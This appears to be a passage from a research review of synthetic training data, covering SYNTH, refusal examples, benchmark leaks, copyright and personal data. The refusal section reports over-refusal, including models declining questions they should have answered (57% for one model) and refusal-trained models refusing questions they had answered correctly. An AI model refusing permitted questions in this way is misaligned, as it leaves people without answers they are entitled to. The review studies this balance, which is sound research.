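The team trained the same 600-million-parameter model on the plain text of English Wikipedia to separate the effect of the data from that of the model's design. They kept the tokenizer and number of training steps the same, which meant about 17 passes through the text. This model couldn't produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions, so they fine-tuned it on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions.

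| Training data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Wikipedia, then fine-tuning | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

Random guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%, so the plain-Wikipedia model had learned almost nothing it could use on the multiple-choice tests. The result is good evidence that SYNTH works better than raw text for a small model, but the reason is less clear. English Wikipedia has about 6.7 million articles, and SYNTH concentrates on fewer than 1% of them. SYNTH also contains reasoning and answers from models that had learned these skills from Gemini. The choice of articles, the repetition, the question format and the stronger teachers could all have contributed.

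The reasoning, at least, explains little of the gap. A version of the model trained without the reasoning scored 41.8% on the multiple-choice tests and 22.0% on the open-ended ones. The TruthfulQA score fell more, from 42.6% to 33.5%, while recall of facts barely changed. Each result comes from a single run.

The team did not report the two factual scores for the plain-Wikipedia model, so this comparison doesn't show whether SYNTH made the model's descriptions more accurate.

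*AFCS*, which generated text from single facts, compared generated and raw text more cleanly, using the same Wikipedia articles for both. It continued the pretraining of existing models on each kind of text and tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying popularity. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 29.8% after training on the generated text and 25.2% after training on the raw articles. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.2% and 32.0%. Presenting the same facts in new forms seems to help models recall them, but the gain in these larger models was about five points.

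### Articles outside the training set

The 500 articles in the factual test were all seeds, so the models may have scored well only because they had memorised their training material. To test them on other articles, the team chose 600 "Good Articles" (articles that Wikipedia's editors have reviewed for quality) that were neither vital articles nor seeds. They matched these to the 500 seed articles by page views and by the share of articles about people. They then compared Baguettotron-MoE with OLMoE, which was trained on web text and also uses about a billion parameters at a time.

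| Model | Articles | Declined to answer | Precision when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | 500 seeds | 19.8% | 81.8% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | 600 others | 66.8% | 61.7% |
| OLMoE | 500 seeds | 0.8% | 82.7% |
| OLMoE | 600 others | 7.2% | 81.1% |

The SYNTH model's refusals clearly depended on what it had learned. If it had only learned to refuse one question in five, the refusal rate would have been about the same for both sets of articles. On the 302 articles whose titles never appeared in SYNTH, the rate was higher still, at 74%. Refusing is useful behaviour in such a small model, and much better than inventing descriptions.

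But the model was far from reliable. It answered about a third of the questions on unfamiliar articles, and 38% of the checkable claims in those answers were false. It also declined a fifth of the questions about its seed articles. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the model had not completed a full pass through SYNTH and may not have learned every article.

OLMoE, the web-trained model, was much more informative. Across the 600 articles, its answers contained 10,581 supported claims and 2,459 contradicted ones, compared with 960 and 596 for Baguettotron-MoE. With all claims pooled, OLMoE got 43% on the stricter score and Baguettotron-MoE got 27%, although Baguettotron-MoE had scored higher on the seeds. Inconclusive claims made up 48% of OLMoE's total, down from 60% on the seeds. The judge had the full text of these articles, so the drop fits the suspicion that comparing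 claims with seed passages had hidden some of what web-trained models know.

The team also excluded refusals because they distort the scores. A statement such as "I have no information about this person" counts as a claim, and the judge labelled many such claims as supported. Including refusals would have raised Baguettotron-MoE's precision on the 600 articles from 62% to 77%.

### What refusal examples can fix

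The 20% of requests with refusals, corrections and hedges probably taught Baguettotron-MoE to decline, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The comparison with OLMoE can't isolate the effect of these examples because the two models' whole training sets differ. The team would have needed to train the same model without the examples, which would also have tested one of SYNTH's most important design choices. This would have been feasible, since training the 600-million-parameter model took about 53 hours on 16 GPUs.

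Earlier work on existing models supports the general idea. *R-Tuning* (2023) trained models to say "I don't know" and found that they were much more accurate on the questions they answered than models that answered every question. Other experiments show that this training has limits.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of wrong answer. In the first, the model has learned so little about the subject that its answer hardly depends on the name in the question. In the second, something it has learned leads it to the wrong answer. For example, a model might say Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he built his career, instead of Honolulu. After fine-tuning on 1,000 refusals to questions of the first kind, Llama 3 8B refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of the second kind. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered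 correctly. When it was trained on refusals to questions of the second kind instead, it refused only 33% of questions of that kind.

Models made the second kind of mistake mainly about popular subjects, because they had learned more about those subjects. This may be why refusals did not bring Baguettotron-MoE above 82% precision on its seeds. It had learned something about most of the subjects in them, so it could recall a wrong date in the same way as a right one. Refusal examples can reduce made-up descriptions of unfamiliar things, but they do little to prevent errors in what the model has learned.

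Refusing too often is the opposite risk. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have answered. According to research reviewed in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), refusals can also fail to carry over to new fields, and later fine-tuning can weaken them.

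*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) controlled this balance by varying the reward a model received for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. A builder using SYNTH's method could similarly vary the 20%, though nobody has shown how this would affect the student models.

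### The source as a ceiling

Refusals help a model handle questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, but they don't add that knowledge. The held-out test shows that the knowledge of a model trained only on SYNTH depends closely on its sources. The dependence isn't complete, since more than half of the checkable claims were correct even for articles whose titles never appeared in SYNTH. The model may have guessed some of these from the subject's name, or learned them from passages that described the subject in other words.

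Using all of Wikipedia would let a model answer more factual questions, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues searched their copy of English Wikipedia for the answers to 1,000 short factual questions from a benchmark called SimpleQA Verified. They found the relevant article for 776 questions, but could verify the answer in that article for only 555. Other articles might contain some of the missing answers, but a model that perfectly remembered the relevant articles would still have no source for many of the questions.

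The other way to raise the ceiling is to choose sources for a particular purpose. The SYNTH team adapted Baguettotron-600M to telecommunications with examples based on Wikipedia articles and technical standards for mobile networks. Its accuracy on a telecommunications benchmark rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. On 50 other questions, a judge model gave the adapted model 67.8 out of 100, compared with 58.7 for a version adapted with Wikipedia alone and 27.8 for the original. The standards contained details that Wikipedia lacked, so better questions about Wikipedia probably couldn't have produced the same improvement. The team did not report whether the adapted model lost any general knowledge.

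The choice of 58,698 articles also determines whose knowledge the model learns. The team acknowledges that it reflects what English-speaking Wikipedia contributors consider important. About 20% of SYNTH is in other languages, but those examples start from the same articles, and the reasoning remains in English. A model trained on it can therefore learn to answer in Polish without learning much about what matters to people in Poland. The team wants to add seeds chosen in each language.

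Wang and colleagues warn that generating many examples from Wikipedia may amplify its bias towards some regions, languages and groups. Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this problem in SYNTH because, as the team points out, the benchmarks favour much the same knowledge as SYNTH's sources.

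## Test questions that enter through shared sources

Benchmarks favour the same knowledge as SYNTH's sources partly because researchers often build tests from the websites that builders use for training data. This also makes test leaks likely, where training data contains questions, or paraphrases of questions, from a benchmark later used to score the model. A builder who has never opened a benchmark can still cause a leak by sampling the pages its questions came from.

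Several well-known benchmarks have sources of this kind:

- Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built *Natural Questions* from real Google searches. Annotators looked at a Wikipedia page from the top five results and marked the answer if the page contained one.
- Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered 95,000 questions with answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles.
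- Lai, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DS-1000*, turned 451 Stack Overflow questions into 1,000 data science problems. They chose popular questions with accepted answers, which a builder would also find attractive.
- For MMLU, the 57-subject test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), students collected questions from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.
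- MedQA, the dataset in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), consists of questions from real and mock medical exams that anyone can read online.

Some builders use benchmark questions as seeds. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, a language model wrote five follow-up questions to each of a large set of questions from Quora and Natural Questions. This may not have leaked any test questions, because the seeds could have come from the more than 300,000 training examples in Natural Questions. But the K2-Horizon team did not filter its data for overlap with that benchmark, so anyone testing the models on it should check for leaks first.

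Test questions can also leak from the teacher model's memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave pretrained models a few test examples and let them continue the list. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, together with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. A teacher developed from a model like ERNIE could reproduce test questions even if its prompt contained only a topic label.

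### Copies, paraphrases and shared facts

One MMLU question is "What type of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich?" A student model could learn the answer, corned beef, from a training example that copies the question, from one that rephrases it as "What is the meat in a reuben sandwich?", or from a Reuben recipe that the teacher model based on a Wikipedia passage.

A copy of a test question in the training data invalidates the score on that question. A benchmark's few thousand questions represent all the similar ones people might ask, and a student that has memorised an answer can get that question right without being able to answer the others. Lai and colleagues showed this with 20 programming problems from a collection that people had copied thousands of times on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex solved them in 72.5% of its attempts. Rewording the problems or changing their layout lowered this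 to 50.8%, and changing the required result, such as from the largest value to the smallest, lowered it to 23.6%. The new problems were no harder for people. In 36% of cases, Codex still gave the answer to the original problem after such a change.

A paraphrase does the same damage, because the student still gets the test question and its answer.

Learning about Reubens from an encyclopedia is ordinary learning, and it gives the student knowledge that MMLU is supposed to measure. The same encyclopedia will also have taught it about sandwiches that aren't in the test. But if the builder picks passages because the test asks about them, the student learns the tested facts without the related ones. Its score then overstates what it has learned in general, much as a test on seed articles alone would have overstated what the SYNTH models had learned.

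*Beyond Surface-Level Similarity* (2025) counts synthetic data as contaminated if it clusters around a benchmark's types of problem, even if it doesn't paraphrase any of the benchmark's questions. That seems too strict, since it would rule out a geometry textbook as preparation for a geometry test. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) examined generated study material that was very similar to benchmark questions (cosine similarity above 0.9). The material covered topics that anyone learning the subject would study.

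Mathematics problems that differ only in their names and numbers are harder to classify. In GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the test set has a puzzle about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, and the training set has nearly the same puzzle about Diane, Alex and Allison. A few such problems are ordinary practice for pupils, but if a teacher model generates hundreds of them from the test itself, they are closer to paraphrases of the test questions.

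### Why word matching misses a paraphrase

Decontamination means searching training data for leaked test questions and removing them. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word pieces. With n set to 8 and whole words, the ten-word Reuben question contains three:

- what type of meat is on a traditional
- type of meat is on a traditional Reuben
- of meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich

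An exact copy contains all three, so the program removes it. The paraphrase shares no run of words with the question longer than "Reuben sandwich". To catch the paraphrase, the program would have to flag two-word matches, which would also remove every recipe for a Reuben. With a larger n, the program can miss even exact copies. OpenAI used 13-grams for GPT-3, but a ten-word question doesn't contain any, so a copy would get through unless it included the answer options.

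The paraphrase in this example appears in FLAN, one of the collections that supplied examples for LaMini-LM and queries for FineInstructions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

### A small model that matched GPT-4

Yang and colleagues tested how much harm such paraphrases could do. They used a language model to reword whole test sets so that n-gram matching no longer detected them, then fine-tuned Llama 2 on the reworded MMLU and GSM8K questions and CodeLlama on the reworded HumanEval problems.

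| Test | Model size | Original model | Trained on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7B | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| MMLU | 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval | 7B | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| HumanEval | 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval. These are worst cases, because the student models trained on the entire test, and did so 16 times in the MMLU experiment. An accidental leak would normally be much smaller.

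Yang and colleagues also compared ways to find the paraphrases, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most leaks and raises few false alarms. On reworded MMLU questions from three subjects, 10-gram matching scored 0. Embeddings did better, but it was hard to choose a similarity threshold for flagging questions. A threshold of 0.8 worked for abstract algebra but missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. One embedding model had an F1 of at least 0.8 on English paraphrases but less than 0.2 on Chinese translations.

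Their own method uses embeddings only to find the training examples most similar to each test question. GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is a paraphrase. The method scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on both English and Chinese versions.

They used this method to find paraphrased test questions in several synthetic datasets. CodeAlpaca, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated using Self-Instruct, contained versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of the test. Evol-Instruct-Code contained versions of 13, and WizardLM's instruction data contained versions of 75 MMLU questions, about 0.5% of that test.

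CodeAlpaca's teacher model had no web page to copy from, so it either reproduced the test problems from its training data or generated them by chance. Chance is plausible for some, such as summing the numbers from 1 to n, which is a standard exercise for beginners. In both cases, the student model was trained on test questions.

### How much do realistic leaks add?

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched all the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model, for "semantic duplicates" of test questions. These are examples that set the same task as a test question, set a more general task that includes it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces,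 a programming contest site. The best standard decontamination method removed only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs, and all the methods together removed only 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

Some of these duplicates are common programming tasks rather than copied or paraphrased test questions. One MBPP problem, for example, is to flatten a nested list, which any large collection of Python code will include. In one experiment, training on MBPP duplicates also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like learning to program than learning a particular test.

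The gains look less legitimate on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples and, for comparison, on a version of that set in which 500 examples were duplicates of questions from half of the test. After ten passes through the data, the duplicates had raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points on that half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. Removing the leaked questions from the test therefore wouldn't fully correct the score.

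The researchers call this dose realistic, but they estimated the rate from MBPP, and Olmo 3's post-training data had no MuSR duplicates. So one might expect a 10-point effect if MuSR's puzzles were as common online as beginners' Python exercises. Training Olmo 3 on the closest matches that weren't duplicates did not have this effect. Accuracy barely changed on MuSR and MBPP and fell on a set of logic puzzles.

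*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) isolated the effect of a leaked answer by inventing 2,048 programming tasks. Each had four options, and nothing in the task revealed which was right, so a model that hadn't seen the answer could only guess. Singh trained two copies of each model, one on the answers to each half of the tasks. Having seen the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Rewording a leaked test doesn't remove this advantage, since the gain was almost the same when Singh paraphrased the tasks and still 2.8 to 5.6 points when the data or code had a different structure.

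Xiao and Cheng (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They ranked 47 public models on original questions from four benchmarks, then on paraphrased versions. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997, apparently because leaks had helped most models about equally.

This doesn't help much when comparing instruction datasets. Such comparisons usually fine-tune the same base model on each dataset, and the leak may be in only one of them. Xiao and Cheng found large shifts in ranking in that situation. One model that other researchers had deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions fell 17 places when the ranking used paraphrases.

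### Tiny shares of the data, larger shares of the test

Builders often report leaks as a share of their training data, which makes the leaks look negligible. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), a 10-gram search of rewritten web text flagged at most 0.057% of the documents, but that is still 5,991 documents, enough to contain many copies of a whole benchmark. The search also misses paraphrases, which matters because a model had rewritten all of the text.

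The K2-Horizon team searched for test questions by matching 8-grams and acknowledges that this method can't find paraphrased or translated questions. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents, but MMLU accounted for 117,227 matches, about eight for every question in its test set. One of the four datasets with the most removed documents was synthetic text that a model had written with web pages in its prompt. Most of the matches were nearly exact copies, so rewriting by a teacher model doesn't reliably change the wording of a test question.

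Overlap between training data and a test is more informative as a share of the test than as a share of the training data. NVIDIA's researchers removed 20,671 examples from their post-training data (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, 2026). These examples were only 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks.

Their method extends Yang and colleagues' idea. It uses n-grams and embeddings to shortlist pairs, then a judge model classifies each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer or method, or just similar in style. The researchers tested it on over 10,000 disguised versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations. It caught 87.5% of them for one benchmark and 79.1% for the other, and wrongly flagged only one of a similar number of harmless examples. This is much better than word matching, though the method missed about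 a fifth of the disguised questions from the second benchmark.

### What FineInstructions and SynthQuestions remove

Patel and colleagues searched for n-gram matches with benchmark test sets twice, first in the users' queries and then in the finished pairs. The second search is needed because their method can recreate a question it has already removed. For example, it can turn a query about the meat in one sandwich into a template about any sandwich, then fill in the template from a page on Reubens. The second search will find a recreated question if it has the same wording as the test, but will probably miss a reworded one. The judge model isn't designed to catch these either, since it scores the pairs for relevance.

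Zhu and colleagues filtered the human conversations from which they drew their worked examples, removing any that resembled requests in AlpacaEval 2.0 or Arena Hard, their two main benchmarks. They describe no such check on the million requests that the model then generated from web pages, so test requests that appear on those pages could still enter the training data.

They also tested their model on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and other benchmarks that the filter doesn't cover. The omission matters more for these benchmarks because their questions have fixed answers that a model can memorise, while AlpacaEval and Arena Hard use open-ended requests and have a judge model compare the responses. Some of the pages came from MathPile, a collection of mathematical text that could easily include problems from a mathematics test.

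### Questions written after the snapshot

A builder can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the student on new questions. If the builder's web pages were copied in March and someone writes the test in April, the pages can't contain its questions. The data used in the teacher's and student's earlier training must also predate the test. The questions should cover facts that were already available in March, because otherwise they mostly test whether the student was trained on recent news.

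Newly written questions can reveal leaks that a comparison with paraphrases misses. Xiao and Cheng's main check compares scores on original and paraphrased questions, so it missed every model trained on the paraphrases. When they compared the paraphrases with new questions of the same kind instead, those models scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases.

A new test question may not be original, since a contest problem written yesterday can depend on an old trick. It also doesn't stay new, because the next copy of the web may include it. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new questions to address this, but that only helps if researchers use the recent ones. NVIDIA's October 2026 report gives scores on LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025, which had been public for well over a year.

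## Copied text, licences and personal data

A shared source can bring test questions into a dataset. It also brings its original wording, which copyright may protect, and sometimes private facts about the people who wrote it or appear in it.

### How much wording survives

Using a topic label copies two or three words from Wikipedia, and using a ready-made question copies a little more, though the teacher model may change the wording. When ChatGPT opened a Baize conversation about a broken Google Play account, the longest run of words it kept from the Quora question was "Google Play Store account".

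Whole pages vary much more. The gardening blog says that lichen "needs light, so you see more of it on a tree that is already losing its leaves". An excerpt would keep all 17 words in order. The revised WebR answer says that "a lot of lichen can mean that a tree is losing its leaves for some other reason", which shares at most three consecutive words with the blog.

| Design | Source wording in the request | Source wording in the answer |
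|---|---|---|
| Topic label (LaMini-LM) | A few words | None from the source |
| Ready-made question (Baize) | Part of one question | None from the source |
| Page behind the request (SynthQuestions) | Names, phrases, perhaps an excerpt | Probably almost none |
| Page for the student to rewrite (WebR) | The whole page | Whatever the rewrite keeps |
| Text turned into a pair (DoG-Instruct) | Some phrases | Most of the words, but not always in the same order |
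| Excerpts (FineInstructions) | Phrases that fill the template | Most of the text |
| Instruction backtranslation | Little | All of the text |

If a request includes a web page, publishing the dataset also publishes a copy of that page. When the training loss covers only the answer, as in Self-Instruct, the student model isn't trained to reproduce the page. Copied text in the answer is riskier because training makes the model more likely to generate it.

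Yang measured how much of each article's wording EntiGraph kept, and compared it with Rephrase, a simpler method in which the teacher just paraphrases the article. For 100 articles, a program counted the runs of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens in the generated text that also occurred in the source article. The table gives these matches as a percentage of all generated tokens.

| Method | 2 tokens | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
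|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph | 23.40% | 3.66% | 0.24% | 0.00% |
| Rephrase | 21.35% | 3.04% | 0.51% | 0.22% |

Longer matching runs are better evidence of copying than two-token runs, since any two English texts share pairs such as "of the". Rephrase has about 22 matching 16-token runs per 10,000 tokens, as many as one copied 37-token sentence would produce. EntiGraph has almost none, probably because its prompts have the teacher discuss how things in the article are related rather than go through the article again.

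These percentages can still amount to a lot of copying, because EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens from 1.3 million. If the rate of 0.24% held for the whole corpus, there would be about 1.1 million matching eight-token runs, nearly one for every token in the sources. These could be the same titles and names repeated thousands of times, or fragments that together cover much of the original text. A builder would have to measure the share of the source that appears in the output to find out which.

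### Safer facts or safer wording

Copyright protects the way an author expresses facts, but not the facts themselves. A rewrite can therefore keep the facts from a gardener's text about lichens without copying its sentences. But each time the teacher model rewrites a text, it may introduce errors, such as dropping the word "may" from a claim or adding a detail about soapy water that wasn't in the original.

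Patel and colleagues set an 80% minimum for excerpted text. This limits what a model can invent, but it also trains the student model to produce the source author's protected wording.

Copyright is harder to assess for fiction, because the author invented the "facts" too. A dataset that retells a novel's plot and characters in detail might infringe copyright without copying any sentences. Some of EntiGraph's sources are science fiction stories, so its low overlap with its sources doesn't rule out infringement of those stories.

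A builder who chooses to rewrite can at least select rewrites that keep the meaning and change the words. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, generate three candidates for each piece of prose and keep the one with the highest value of

similarity in meaning − overlap in wording

The first term, for meaning, compares the features that a separate language model detects in the two texts. The second, for wording, averages three measures: the overlap between the texts' sets of words, the share of the original's three-word runs that also appear in the candidate, and the same share for five-character runs. A candidate with 0.95 for meaning and 0.60 for wording scores 0.35, so it ranks below one with 0.90 and 0.25, which scores 0.65.

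This rule selects for overall similarity, so it might still choose a rewrite with one wrong date. The method also leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. Copyright can protect code, so a rewritten Stack Overflow answer could still contain the most valuable protected part of the original.

### Do students reproduce the originals less often?

The best evidence that they do is indirect. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 on Wikipedia texts and another on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style. For each model, they then measured the probability that an original text looked more familiar to it than a text from outside the fine-tuning data. This score, called AUC, is 0.5 at chance.

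The simplest test, which uses the model's prediction error, had an AUC of 1.000 after training on the originals and 0.539 after training on the rewrites. The AUCs of four other tests fell to between 0.521 and 0.603. When set to wrongly flag 5% of the outside texts, the simplest test detected all the originals if the model had trained on them and 4% if it had trained on the rewrites, which is no better than chance.

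Ertan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran nine tests on Llama 3.2 3B using five kinds of text, including Wikipedia and research papers. The tests worked much less well when the model had trained on paraphrases, though some signal remained in certain cases.

These tests measure recognition rather than reproduction, but a model that could reproduce an article word for word should also recognise it strongly. The results therefore suggest that models learn little of the original wording from rewrites. However, a lyrical rewrite changes a text far more than a factual one would. A direct test would train one model on originals and another on ordinary rewrites, then count how often each reproduces the exact continuation of an original passage.

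In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) gave each model the first 50 tokens of an example from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. An ordinary fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters did so for 0.17% of examples from FineWeb and 0.0091% from Nemotron-CC-v2, a synthetic dataset. Synthetic text therefore seems harder to memorise, although the two datasets differ in other ways, and the study did not compare rewrites with their originals.

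The same study found a risk even for datasets that use no source text, because a teacher model may have memorised passages in its own training and can pass them on. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinary fine-tuned model had not. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities picked up only 18 of these, and students trained on text the teacher wrote picked up 2.7 times as many.

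Repetition makes memorisation more likely. *Hubble* (2025) inserted one of two paraphrases into a model's pretraining data, then checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models began to favour the inserted wording after as few as four copies. This effect is much weaker than reproducing a passage, but a builder who generates many answers from one page can easily repeat a sentence four times. Several passes through a small fine-tuning set add further repetitions.

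Even perfect rewriting of the source text can't remove what the student model learned in pretraining. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning models to expand plot summaries into full text made them reproduce long passages from copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data. This task resembles instruction backtranslation, so applying that method to novels might make a model reproduce passages from other novels.

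Builders can use preference training to make a model less likely to reproduce memorised text. *ParaPO* (2025) trains a model to prefer a paraphrase to a passage it has memorised. This lowered the probability of text the model had probably memorised more than that of other text. A match with a known text doesn't prove copying, however. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models sometimes complete a passage exactly without having seen that exact passage in training.

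### What the licences ask for

Wikipedia publishes its text under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-SA 4.0, while Wikidata uses CC0, which sets no conditions (*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, 2026). Under CC BY-SA, anyone who shares the text must credit its authors, link to the licence and mark any changes. Anyone who shares an adapted version must also use the same licence or a compatible one, a condition called share-alike.

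A dataset that includes Wikipedia passages can give the required credit by linking each entry to its source article. The share-alike condition clearly applies to copied passages and probably to close paraphrases, but not to bare facts. It is an open question whether a model trained on the text counts as an adaptation.

SYNTH uses passages from Wikipedia and Wikibooks under CC BY-SA, but *It's All Training* gives the dataset's own licence as CC BY 4.0, which has no share-alike condition. The CC BY licence is easier to defend for examples that restate facts in new words than for examples whose prompts include up to ten source passages.

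van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, left Wikipedia out of their Dutch training data. They assume that a model could count as an adaptation, in which case share-alike would also apply to the model, and they wanted companies to be free to choose their own terms. They also excluded text that a language model writes from memory, because nobody can trace where its facts came from. Their rule would exclude LaMini-LM's answers, even though these copy nothing from Wikipedia.

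Instead, they used Wikidata. Scripts turned its entries into Dutch sentences, and a language model made the sentences less repetitive. The result still read less naturally than human writing, and facts from a properly licensed source can still be out of date. In their sample sentence, Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange, which passed to his daughter when he became king in 2013.

Ordinary web pages often have no licence statement, which normally means the author has reserved all rights. When a page does mention a licence, it may cover only part of the page. For example, a CC BY notice in the footer might apply only to the site's icons, and a simple search would wrongly treat the articles as free to use. To reduce such mistakes, van Oort and colleagues recorded where the licence appeared on each page and kept only pages where it was in the header or footer. They also removed whole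 sites with unsuitable licences and checked the rest by hand.

Stack Overflow's users publish their posts under CC BY-SA too, in a version that depends on the post's date. Credit should therefore go to the person who wrote the answer as well as to the site. In 2024, Stack Exchange began requiring people who download its data dump, a file of all public posts, to agree that the file was for their own use and for projects that don't train a large language model. The Creative Commons licence doesn't have this restriction, so a builder has to consider both the posts' licence and the terms of the download.

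Quora doesn't put its users' posts under an open licence. It released its question pairs in 2017 for non-commercial use, subject to its terms of service. Xu and colleagues released Baize and its data for research only, and wrote that their method avoids third-party copyright problems "as long as the seed dataset has a proper license". A short practical question may have little copyright protection, but a site's terms can still limit how people who accept them use it.

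### Rulings in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, these cases depend mostly on fair use, a defence judged by factors including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, a federal court in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use. The court did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies Anthropic had kept in its library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Ertan and colleagues point out that the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

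Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same district granted Meta's motion in *Kadrey v. Meta* on fair use grounds, in an order listed in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The judge stressed that the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

An earlier case, closer to the making of instruction data, shows that turning a source into questions doesn't automatically remove the copyright problem. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on questions and answers that lawyers had written with the help of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The lawyers had been told not to simply copy the headnotes, but in February 2025 a federal court in Delaware found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 of them and rejected its fair use defence. Ross's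 tool competed with Westlaw and did not generate text. The company appealed the ruling.

All three decisions came from trial courts, whose rulings don't bind other courts. In a preliminary version of its report on AI training, published in May 2025, the US Copyright Office expected some training to qualify as fair use and some not to.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rights holder has opted out. For online text, the opt-out must be machine-readable, but it can take many forms. Van Oort and colleagues found no tool that reliably detects all of them, so they did not rely on the usual check of a site's robots.txt file. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including these opt-outs.

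In November 2025, a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which represents German songwriters. The court found that both the lyrics a model has memorised and the lyrics it outputs can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Under the court's reasoning, a builder who trains a model on excerpts could face a claim over what the model has stored as well as what it outputs.

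### People in forum posts

Rewriting helps with copyright because it changes the words and keeps the facts. For privacy, the facts are the problem. Consider an invented forum post:

> I look after the orchard at the primary school in Elmsby. Since my stroke in May I can't climb a ladder. Can the lichen wait until spring? My number is 555 0142.

Pattern-matching filters can remove the phone number and catch email addresses, but the job, the village and the stroke still identify the person to anyone who lives nearby. If a teacher model rewrites the post as a request from "a school gardener in Elmsby recovering from a stroke", it changes nearly all the wording but keeps the sensitive details. One remedy is Generative Data Refinement, in which a model rewrites only the private details.

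Templates handle this post better, because "Can (a garden problem) wait until (a season)?" contains nothing about its author. But FineInstructions then fills the template from a web page, which may be somebody else's post. The published FineInstructions answer about diabetes came from a mailing list where people discussed their own health. Patel and colleagues removed harmful queries with OpenAI's moderation tool, which is designed to detect content such as hate and violence, not personal details.

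Xu and colleagues warned that conversations from ShareGPT, the site that supplied Vicuna's training conversations, could contain highly sensitive personal information. Baize's one-sentence Quora questions are less likely to contain it than those conversations or full Stack Overflow posts, where programmers sometimes paste in logs or settings with email addresses and passwords.

Papers disagree about how often a student model would reproduce this information. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that memorisation can leak phone numbers, email addresses and other identifiers. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI and privacy, argues that exact repetition of pretraining text is an overstated threat, especially for text that appeared fewer than four times. That is less reassuring for a dataset with many examples per post, because the same details could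 appear four times or more. If the dataset is published, anyone can also read the information directly, without extracting it from a model.

Personal data is easier to filter from structured sources. Van Oort and colleagues filtered their Wikidata text by removing entries about people without a Wikipedia page, on the grounds that people with a page are public figures. They could do this because Wikidata marks which entries describe people. A forum post has no such labels, and its writer may discuss a relative or colleague who never used the site.

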